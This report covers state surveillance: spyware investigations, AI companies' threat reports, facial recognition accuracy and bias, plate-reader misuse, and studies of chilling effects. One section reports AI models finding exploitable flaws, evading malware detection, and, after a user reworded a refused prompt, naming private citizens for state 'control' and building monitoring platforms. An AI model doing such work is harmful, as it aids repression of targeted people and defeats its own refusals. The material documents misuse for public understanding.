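In its accounts of the Graphite cases and the student's infection, Citizen Lab doesn't mention AI being used in either the attacks or the investigations. The researchers worked from tips, search patterns and phone logs. Paragon and NSO may still use AI to find flaws, since investigators can't tell from an infected phone how the attackers developed their method.

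There is better evidence that other attackers use AI to find software flaws. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. Claude examined a product's software, proposed possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in a laboratory. In one month, one such process identified more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment rather than phones.

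Anthropic also describes Russian-speaking spies whose tools included malware for Android phones and iPhones, which they delivered to hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi services. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. If attackers can do this faster than security companies update their products, a new detection method won't stop them for long. Anthropic does not report that AI found the phone flaws the tools exploited.

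Defenders can use the same kind of model to search for flaws. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, used an unreleased model to find and exploit thousands of critical flaws in software, including major operating systems. Once a flaw is fixed, no spyware company can use it on phones that have the update, but a company needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed.

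### Monitoring tools built with chatbots

AI companies have also banned users who wanted help monitoring people. The table lists cases from OpenAI's October 2025 report, Anthropic's September 2026 report, OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) and OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026). Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) is the source for what happened in Mali afterward.

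| Reported by | Purpose | What the model did | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Finding calls to protest about human rights in China | Debugged code and wrote sales pitches | Operators said so, but OpenAI couldn't confirm it |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Scanning social media for political, ethnic and religious content | Wrote project plans and promotional material | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Warning of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs | Drafted a proposal | Unknown |
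| OpenAI, June 2026 | Monitoring "key persons" online | Gave general advice on storing data | Unknown |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Intercepting communications on all of Mali's mobile networks | Designed the software | Yes, with other models |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Helped build the platform and classified posts | Pilot stage |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Investigating religious figures for a Chinese government office | Translated sources and wrote dossiers | Yes |
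| Anthropic, September 2026 | Monitoring online opinion for a Chinese city's police | Queried a government database and wrote daily reports | Yes |

In OpenAI's cases the model mostly wrote about surveillance tools or repaired their code, while in several of Anthropic's it did the surveillance work itself. Each company chose which cases to publish, so the difference doesn't prove that such use is growing. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones and aren't typical.

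Anthropic reports that the religious affairs office, which once had many teams of analysts, is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but hasn't fundamentally changed whom governments target. The operators didn't use Anthropic's most powerful models.

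The companies know about these cases because they can see what users type and upload. OpenAI inferred that the protest-monitoring accounts were probably Chinese because their users wrote in Chinese and worked mainland business hours. One user in the religious affairs case told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Anthropic found that the Gulf platform's capabilities closely matched those in a surveillance company's leaked brochure, which an earlier investigation had examined. But AI companies usually can't see what users do with the output. Outsiders can check even less in these cases, whereas the Geedge leak let them run the censorship software themselves.

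OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on operations to silence critics. The reports mentioned a campaign that falsely announced a dissident's death, and OpenAI found a matching fake obituary from 2023 online. The user had also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a report on that campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

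Refusals were unreliable in Anthropic's cases too. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest in China. But after the user changed the prompt, it named ten private citizens to target for "control", which could include coercive questioning or close monitoring of their movements. Claude did refuse several requests for covert interrogation from someone using it to recruit informants against Uyghurs in Syria.

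Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to surveillance, but Klein says some users move to open-source models when Anthropic's restrictions become too inconvenient. Mali's government ran its finished platform on its own computers with other models. In the code for the protest-monitoring tool that OpenAI found, the model named most often was Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. A ban can therefore interrupt and expose the work, but the user keeps any software they already have, and the company can no longer see what they do next.

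### Mapping cameras and detecting fake cell towers

License-plate readers are in public view, so they take less expertise to find than spyware. Volunteers record the cameras' locations on DeFlock, an online map. In early 2025 the camera company Flock sent the map's founder, Will Freeman, a legal letter claiming that the name harmed its trademark, but Freeman kept the site online. Drivers can use the map to plan a route around the cameras, and residents can cite it when asking their city council why there are so many. If the map shows no cameras on a street, it may be because no volunteer has checked there.

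Fake cell towers, or cell-site simulators, are harder to find. They imitate a phone company's tower so that nearby phones connect to them, which lets police identify and locate the phones. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, released Rayhunter, free software that runs on a cheap mobile hotspot. It checks for suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to move the hotspot to an outdated network with weaker security. A real tower can occasionally behave oddly too, so an alert isn't proof of surveillance, and it doesn't identify the operator.

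Official records sometimes fill that gap, but authorities don't always volunteer them. Canada's public safety minister refused to say which companies supply the national police with spyware. Citizen Lab learned from a 2023 search warrant application that Toronto's police had also acquired spyware, but not where they got it.

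## Evaluations and records of police cameras

Investigators have to infer how governments use spyware from traces on phones and servers. Police use of live facial recognition cameras is better documented, at least in Britain, where forces publish how many faces they scan and how many alerts follow. A government laboratory has also tested the facial recognition software in the street. American police publish much less, so outsiders learn of their errors mainly from lawsuits and news reports.

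### Benchmarks and a test in the street

NIST's benchmark compares recognizers on still photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, reports that its latest entry came first in all the mugshot tests and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. The algorithms are evidently still improving, but a vendor chooses which results to publicize, and a percentage reduction doesn't show how many people the software will miss in police use. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that misses depend strongly on image quality, which is harder to control when people are walking past a police van than when they are posing for a mugshot.

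*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a more realistic test by the National Physical Laboratory. In July and August 2022, volunteers mixed with the crowd at five police deployments in London and Cardiff and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. Staff scanned their badges on each walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when. It later replayed the video through the NEC software that both police forces used, with the volunteers on the watchlist to count misses and off it to count false positives. The watchlist also held 178,000 other faces, at least ten times as many as a real one, because a shorter list would have produced too few errors to measure.

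| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate, 178,000 faces | Estimated rate, 10,000 faces | Volunteers falsely matched (Asian / Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
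| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

In the main result, the software found 89% of targets with a watchlist of 10,000, and its false positive rate was 0.017%, or about one in 6,000. In earlier police trials, an older version found about 72% of targets, with a false positive rate of about 0.1% on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people. The newer version's false positive rate was about a sixth of the older version's, despite the much longer watchlist.

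Crowds helped people escape recognition. At a threshold of 0.60, recall was 91% when up to 70 people a minute were walking toward the camera and 85% when there were more. On the busiest day, the software found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them.

The test may overstate how many wanted people the cameras find. The watchlist had recent, high-quality photographs of the volunteers, and the organizers asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Mansfield notes that some people in a real crowd will not show their faces, on purpose or by accident, but the study covers only people who did.

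### London's record for 2026

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* lists every use of live facial recognition by London's main police force from January 6 to October 16. All 295 entries show a threshold of 0.64, and the watchlists had about 14,900 to 18,800 faces. The entries total an estimated 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts, 17 false alerts and 1,496 arrests.

That is one false alert per 273,000 faces and a precision of 99.4%. The police list about 50 other alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all 50 or so were wrong, precision would be about 98%. The force itself decides which alerts were false, and its record contains clerical errors, such as giving the rate for one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008%, a hundredth of the correct figure. But the errors would have to be very large to change the overall result.

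This record is better evidence about false positives than the street test, because a test with 4,000 walks can't measure an error that happens once in 273,000 faces. The record doesn't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows who walked past without an alert. If recall was 79%, as in the street test at the same threshold, about 3,600 people on the watchlists passed the cameras and about 760 of them went unnoticed. The true number of misses could easily be higher, since the police can't choose how good their watchlist photographs are.

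These figures also give the number of false alerts to expect at a busy site. On July 23, the cameras at Oxford Circus saw an estimated 50,465 faces. At the average rate for the year, that gives

$$50{,}465\times\frac{17}{4{,}646{,}590}\approx 0.18$$

false alerts, or about one in every five or six such days. The police recorded 12 alerts there that day, none of them false. A permanent network that scanned five million faces a day would produce about 18 false alerts daily at the same rate. True alerts probably wouldn't increase as much, because there are fewer than 19,000 people on the list and the police keep arresting some of them. As the base-rate formula implies, precision would then fall even if the software stayed the same.

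The result also depends on the strict threshold. Scaling the street test's results to a watchlist of about 18,000 suggests that the software's default threshold of 0.60 would have produced roughly 220 more true alerts over the same period, but about 1,200 false alerts instead of 17, for a precision of about 73%. This estimate is rough because it relies on ten false positives from six volunteers, and the police may have updated the software since 2022.

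Other British forces report few false alerts too. According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, Sussex Police called the technology "100 percent" accurate after scans of 180,000 faces produced 61 alerts, all correct. With that many faces, the true rate could still be as high as one false alert per 60,000. That figure of "100 percent" also excludes anyone the cameras missed. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows 42 alerts in five deployments between December 19 and January 14. None were false, but only 14 led to an arrest.

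A system can make almost no errors and still be of little use. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. At the Metropolitan Police's average rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests. The most likely explanation is that few people on the rail police's watchlist passed the cameras, which is the risk of searching for rare targets.

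### What the police gain

Police defend the cameras mainly by citing arrests. Mark Rowley, the commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, says in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* that the cameras have led to more than 2,100 arrests, including of people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and sexual offenses against children. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* says less favorably that scanning 3.5 million faces in 2025 resulted in "just 1,010 arrests". Both descriptions are fair. Each of those arrests took about 3,500 scans, but a scan doesn't delay a passer-by, and without the software officers would have little hope of picking one wanted stranger out of thousands.

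The number of arrests doesn't show how many of those arrested would have been caught anyway, or how many were later convicted. About half of the alerts in 2026 led to no arrest, although the software had usually identified the right person.

The police also claim that the cameras reduce crime. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, they attached cameras to street furniture instead of using vans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned, 173 arrests, one false alert, and 10.5% less crime than a year earlier. That is one arrest per 2,700 faces, a slightly higher rate than the force's average for 2026.

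The drop in crime is much weaker evidence than the arrests. It is measured only against Croydon's own figures from a year earlier, so anything else that changed in that year could have caused the drop. The police had also chosen Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, and unusually high rates often fall without any intervention. The force's claim that facial recognition contributed to London's record-low murder rate has the same problem on a larger scale.

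The best attempt to isolate an effect seems to be a 2024 study by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues. It compared 268 US cities, which had adopted police facial recognition at different times or not at all, and found lower rates of homicide and other serious violence after adoption. The comparison accounts for nationwide trends and lasting differences between cities, but it can't rule out that other equipment or policies introduced at the same time explain the result. It also concerns searches in investigations more than live cameras. London could test the effect of live cameras more directly by randomly choosing which of several suitable places get them on a given day and comparing crime afterward.

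### Errors by ethnicity and sex

The same threshold can produce different error rates in different groups. NIST illustrates this with a recognizer that produces more false positives and fewer misses in one group than in another. This can happen if the recognizer generally gives higher similarity scores to pairs of faces from the first group. Innocent people in that group are then more likely to trigger a false alert, and wanted people in it are more likely to trigger a correct one.

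In the street test, false positives were clearly unequal by race only at low thresholds. At 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers whom the software falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. At 0.60 there were too few errors to establish a difference, and at 0.64 there were no errors. The software found 90% of men, 87% of women and 83% of Black women at 0.60. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the lower rate for Black women came close.

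The Metropolitan Police's own false alerts look less even across ethnic groups. Eight of the ten false alerts from September 2024 to September 2025 involved Black people, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force says that the sample is very small, which is true, and that the imbalance isn't statistically significant, which is doubtful. If false alerts affected passers-by at random, there would be a less than 5% chance of eight or more in ten involving Black people, unless at least about half of passers-by were Black. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, though the share near the cameras may well be higher. The watchlist could also contribute, because a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more people to resemble. That would explain the imbalance without any flaw in the software, but the effect on the people stopped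 would be the same. The 2026 record doesn't include the ethnicity of the 17 people involved in false alerts.

Researchers from the University of Cambridge recruited nearly 200 people to walk past police cameras in Essex, and the software identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Computer Weekly reports that the software was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly more likely to identify Black participants than those from other groups. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, pointed out that a Black offender who walks past these cameras is therefore more likely to be caught. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force suspended its cameras. The force now believes that an updated algorithm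 has corrected the disparity.

Corsight supplied Essex's software. The National Physical Laboratory had found no significant differences between groups in a Corsight system at two of the three thresholds it considered, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. That test reused the footage from London and Cardiff. Finding no significant differences with one set of cameras and settings evidently doesn't guarantee the same result with another, so each force needs to test its own installation.

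The largest measured differences are in the older Cognitec software for searching the Police National Database. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found a far higher false positive rate for Black subjects than for white subjects, and among Black subjects the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. DIGIT quotes the laboratory's analysts as saying that the bias appeared in a "limited set of circumstances". The software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. But British police were still using the old version when the laboratory tested it.

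### Handheld scanners and larger networks

At least 13 British forces have used live facial recognition. The home secretary said in January 2026 that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50. London's police planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

In November 2026 the force began a six-month trial of handheld recognition. Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), an issue of a daily surveillance news digest, says that 100 officers can photograph suspects with a phone, without their consent, and compare the photos with a million custody images. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, calls the scans intrusive. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) lists three forces that were deploying, testing or evaluating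 mobile recognition, including Western Australia's.

The National Physical Laboratory had tested this method in 2022. The software ranked the right person first among 178,400 faces for every phone photograph of a volunteer. But every volunteer was in the database. The system had no threshold and returned the six closest faces, so if the police had never photographed someone, it would have returned six other people.

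A threshold could prevent most of this. Apart from identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. In five searches the right person scored lower than that, mostly because of reflections in their glasses. A threshold of 0.66 would have excluded every wrong match except the twins, and missed only those five people. A database of a million faces would require a stricter threshold or a careful check by the officer. Disguises are less useful here than in front of a street camera, since an officer who gets a poor picture can take another.

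404 Media reported in June 2025 that US immigration officers could use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone at them. According to a government document the site later published, people can't refuse the scan and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years. In January 2026 the site reported that the app had returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman. One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate, and the immigration authorities don't publish a record like London's that would make this possible.

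Hong Kong's planned expansion involves far more cameras than London's. Its government told legislators in 2025 that it planned to expand a police camera program from about 4,000 cameras to 60,000 by 2028, and officials expected to add facial recognition. Someone in London can sometimes avoid a van by taking another street, but that is much harder in a city with cameras on most routes.

### Tracking people and cars without a face

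Other software follows people by their clothes and build. An investigator marks a person in one video or enters a description, such as a red jacket and a backpack. A neural network turns each image of a person in the other recordings into an embedding of the whole body instead of the face, and the software lists the closest matches with their times and places. These matches show the person's route but usually not their name. The police need only one good sighting to identify them, for instance where they pay by card, get into a car or uncover their face.

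In May 2025, MIT Technology Review described Track, a product that follows people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Its maker, Veritone, said it had 400 customers, including American police departments and universities. Veritone's chief executive presented Track as a way to follow people where the law restricts facial recognition or the face isn't visible. A law that bans only the use of facial features leaves this kind of tracking legal.

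A conspicuous disguise makes this tracking easier. Changing clothes is a better defense, but only if no camera records the change, because the software depends on features that stay the same from one camera to the next. Long routes are also likely to contain errors, since many people in an ordinary crowd wear similar dark coats. Independent tests of Track's accuracy in police use are hard to find.

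An officer can search records from Flock's plate readers by a vehicle's appearance, without knowing its plate number, and a detailed description may fit only a few cars in a town.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

London's low rate of false alerts is of little use in judging the American arrests that have drawn the most criticism. Most of those arrests began with an investigator searching a database for a face from a security video. Such searches usually have no threshold, so avoiding errors depends almost entirely on the investigator.

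A face recognition search led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, Robert Williams, for theft. In 2018 someone stole watches from a shop in the city. A search using a poor frame from the shop's video returned Williams's old driver's license photograph. Police put the photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and in January 2020 the police arrested him at home and held him for about 30 hours.

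The lineup mostly repeated the evidence from the face search. Software that searches millions of photographs for the face most like the thief's will find somebody who looks like the thief. A witness who then compares that person with five people chosen in the ordinary way will probably pick the person the software found, whether or not the match is right. Independent evidence has to come from something other than appearance, such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or an alibi.

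Police have often failed to look for independent evidence against people whom facial recognition software suggested. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested such people without any. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. A reviewer who is told that a computer found a match may look for reasons to accept it and miss an obvious reason to reject it.

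The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests. Later counts were at least nine by March 2026 and over a dozen by June. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they are all minimums from different dates, and counters can disagree about cases in which facial recognition was only one of several leads. A case becomes known only if the person learns that the police used facial recognition, which police reports don't always mention. The counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police make or how many innocent people they have questioned without arresting them.

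Britain's Metropolitan Police says none of its false live alerts has led to an arrest. Officers can compare the person in front of them with the watchlist photograph and ask for identification, which gives them a chance to catch a false match within minutes. But SC Media reports that Big Brother Watch has cited a man's wrongful arrest by British police after a facial recognition match.

### Misuse of accurate plate readers

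A plate reader that works correctly can still harm people if an officer searches it without a good reason. Police departments that use Flock's cameras can share their records, so one officer can search far beyond the local area. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that search records showed more than 4,000 searches by local and state police, either for federal agencies or with immigration listed as the reason. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock at the time, but it didn't need one as long as local officers ran searches for it. A town that bought cameras to find stolen cars may not have known that they were also used for immigration enforcement.

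Some officers have used plate readers for private purposes. In Sedgwick, Kansas, the police chief looked up his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in about four months. The November 20, 2026, issue of Crow's Nest lists four officers who were charged or resigned over misuse of plate-reader data. Such cases are rare compared with the number of searches, but the number of known cases is again a minimum.

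The system records who searched for each plate and the reason they entered, and outsiders could use these records to discover both kinds of misuse. But an officer can hide the real purpose of a search by typing "investigation", and the records deter misuse only if someone reads them. Drivers can't tell from the roadside whether a search is legitimate, and the law requires them to keep their plates readable.

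## Studies of how people behave when they are watched

Police records include the people whom cameras scan and officers arrest, but not those who stayed away from a march because they expected cameras there. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech, reading or assembly because somebody may be watching. The effect can occur even if the recognition system is inaccurate or doesn't work at all, as long as people believe it works.

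The effect of surveillance on behavior is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would have said or done without it. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on how this problem affects courts. If courts accept people's own word that surveillance silenced them, anyone can claim it, but people often cannot produce better evidence of speech that never happened.

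### Wikipedia before and after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism and counted their page views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million after them.

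That comparison can't separate a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2 D_t+\beta_3 D_t\,(t-t_0)+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $t_0$ is the month of the leaks, and $D_t$ is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterward. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the sudden change in views, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the monthly trend.

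Across all 48 articles, views immediately dropped by about 995,000, a third of the total for May 2013, but the trend didn't change significantly. The article on Hamas had two enormous peaks during wars in Gaza. Without it, the immediate drop was 24%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000. Excluding this one article therefore makes the chill look lasting rather than temporary.

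Leaving it out is reasonable because the peaks clearly reflect the wars, but they also show how strongly news affects this kind of traffic. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks, which would make the later drop look larger. Penney compared the articles with other security-related ones and with Wikipedia's most popular pages, but had no true control group because the leaks could have affected every reader.

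### Telling people about surveillance

Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by choosing at random who gets information about surveillance. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a short news article every three days for six weeks. Each time, they randomly chose whether the person got a version about data collection. On abortion, for example, one version covered a new ban in US states, and the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how the data might be used.

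After reading the surveillance version, people were less comfortable sharing their opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information and pasted in a result fell by 13%, and the odds that they answered a personal question fell by 23%.

These effects are small, and surveillance may not explain all of them. The surveillance versions raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort. Some of the drop in comfort may come from other differences between the stories, since an article about women deleting apps out of fear is alarming in itself. But Festic and colleagues argue that they probably underestimated the everyday effect. Their participants already lived with constant data collection, and some said in focus groups that they held back more in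 daily life than in a study by a university they trusted.

People who happened to receive more surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching for information, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. The nonsignificant results are weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because most people received about 13 of the 19 surveillance versions and so differed little in exposure.

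Other researchers have found no effect. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), who taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection and privacy. None of the lessons significantly changed what the students did. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which the social network X stopped showing the public who had "liked" a post. People didn't engage more with posts that could hurt their reputation, but X and the author of a post could still see who liked it.

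*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which being named in front of one's peers had a much larger effect. The researchers asked 298 students to vote on a socially controversial issue. When they linked names to votes, abstention rose from 21.7% to 37.1%, and support for the controversial position fell from 43.4% to 22.9%. Students in a third group could set the condition that their names would become public only if a large enough share of the votes agreed with theirs. Participation and support for the controversial position then stayed close to the levels under secret voting, although a third of the students ended up with public votes. The students seem to have feared standing alone more than being identified.

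### Expecting others to stay home

Protests depend on numbers, so surveillance can weaken them by changing what people expect of each other. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports a 2019 experiment that tested this with 539 students at two Chinese universities. The participants read about a university that had forced its students into worse dormitories without a refund, and whose students were discussing a complaint to the Ministry of Education. One group then read that the university was monitoring students online, another that it was using student informers, and a third that it didn't know who was taking part. The participants answered on paper because an online survey might have made them cautious.

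The main results come from the 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about the surveillance.

| Outcome | Average | Change with digital surveillance | Change with informers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own willingness to protest (1–4) | 2.3 | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Expected share of others who would join | 43.7% | −15.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | 6.1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
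| Approval of the university authority (0–10) | 5.2 | Not significant | −1.4 |

Digital surveillance thus discouraged protest about as much as informers did, but caused less distrust and resentment. Xu's analysis suggests that it worked mainly by lowering students' expectations of turnout. This explanation is less certain because Xu didn't assign those expectations at random. The dispute was also hypothetical, and the comparison group was guaranteed anonymity, which real protesters seldom are, so adding surveillance to an ordinary campus may have a smaller effect.

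### Polling stations and places of worship

There is less evidence about what people do when they face a real camera. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Voter Turnout*, Allie (2023) studied a pilot in Telangana, India, in which the state randomly chose polling stations for facial recognition. Turnout was lower at those stations. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from real votes and randomly chosen stations, but the pilot was small. Allie gives two explanations besides fear of surveillance. The technology may have caused practical problems, or it may have reduced fraudulent voting, in which case lower turnout would be an improvement.

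Interviews can reveal motives that don't show up in turnout figures. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam who said worshippers were staying home because of a police camera outside the mosque. In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes participants who posted less and expressed fewer emotions once they knew the study was monitoring their social media use. These accounts show that some people react this way, but they don't show how many do.

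A better test may soon be possible in London. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) reports that police used live facial recognition at an anti-immigration protest on May 16. If police use it at only some marches, researchers could compare attendance, though police would probably choose the marches where they expect trouble, which could bias the comparison.

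### Unrest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

They first asked whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

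Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When there are protests elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether people protest in that area too, but it gives police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere. When the researchers used only the unrest that these factors predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35–0.38 standard deviations. It remained after they accounted for local income and government revenue, which weather can also affect.

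The next step was to find out whether the purchases worked. A simple comparison would be misleading, because police buy the technology where unrest is already common. The researchers instead asked whether the same favorable weather produced less unrest in places that had bought more of it:

$$U=\beta_1 A+\beta_2 W+\beta_3\,WA+\text{controls}.$$

$U$ is unrest, $W$ is how favorable conditions are to unrest, and $A$ is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, all in standard deviations. The estimates were $\beta_2=0.918$ and $\beta_3=-0.227$. Where police had bought an average amount, a one standard deviation rise in $W$ raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where they had bought one standard deviation more, the increase was 0.691, about a quarter less. With both facial recognition and cameras, the increase shrank by more than half.

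This second step is weaker than the first because the purchases, unlike the weather, weren't close to random, so places that bought more may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked two alternative explanations. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and other public bodies had no significant effect, and neither did earlier unrest. These checks help, but the main estimate, −0.227, is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual 5% standard of significance, although versions that account for differences in population meet it. If we treat the estimates for police and non-police purchases as independent, the difference between them isn't statistically significant.

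The measure of unrest is also imperfect. It comes from news reports, and only about a quarter of the events were protests, according to the paper's summary figures. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for each type of event, so censorship of the most sensitive events is less likely to explain the pattern. But if officials who buy facial recognition also get better at keeping all kinds of unrest out of the news, the data would show a decline that didn't happen.

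*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a more recent conference paper from August 2026, uses a larger record of protests. It links 136,330 protests in China to police purchases and to cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total, and Beraja and colleagues also found that cameras alone didn't suppress unrest. In the most heavily monitored spots, cameras reduced protest within 200 meters, but some of it may have moved 200 to 400 meters away. Protesters can avoid a camera by walking around the corner, but that doesn't help an organizer whom the police have already identified.

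Neither paper proves a chilling effect, because police can also prevent a protest by detaining its organizers. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) summarizes work by the sociologist Han Zhang, who stresses that information doesn't prevent protest unless local police and neighborhood workers act on it. A purchase contract doesn't show whether they did.

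Protest may also help improve the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, within two years of winning their first police contract after local unrest, and some of these products were for commercial customers. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Do people get used to it?

Some scholars think people adapt to surveillance and any chill soon fades. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* notes that a dip in Google searches after the Snowden leaks lasted only a few months. In the Swiss experiment, people's comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the six weeks, even though they also felt more watched. This rise was larger than the drop caused by a surveillance article. However, they may have just got used to the study, and they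 became less willing to disclose personal information.

A few people even became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. Festic and colleagues suggest that they were reacting against a threat to their freedom. Hong Kong may be an example outside the laboratory. Mak and colleagues (2024), whose study they cite, surveyed 504 people there before and after the national security law took effect and found no direct chill on expression. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but those who feared it took more care of their privacy and were more politically active. A survey can't establish whether the fear caused this behavior or the behavior caused the fear, and the most frightened people may not have answered.

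Others may welcome surveillance because it makes them feel safer. The Social Science Research Council describes strong public support for it in China. That support depends partly on what people think the surveillance is for. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents, in which support fell when people learned that the state used surveillance for mass monitoring and targeted repression. Support fell most for intrusive methods such as monitoring phone use.

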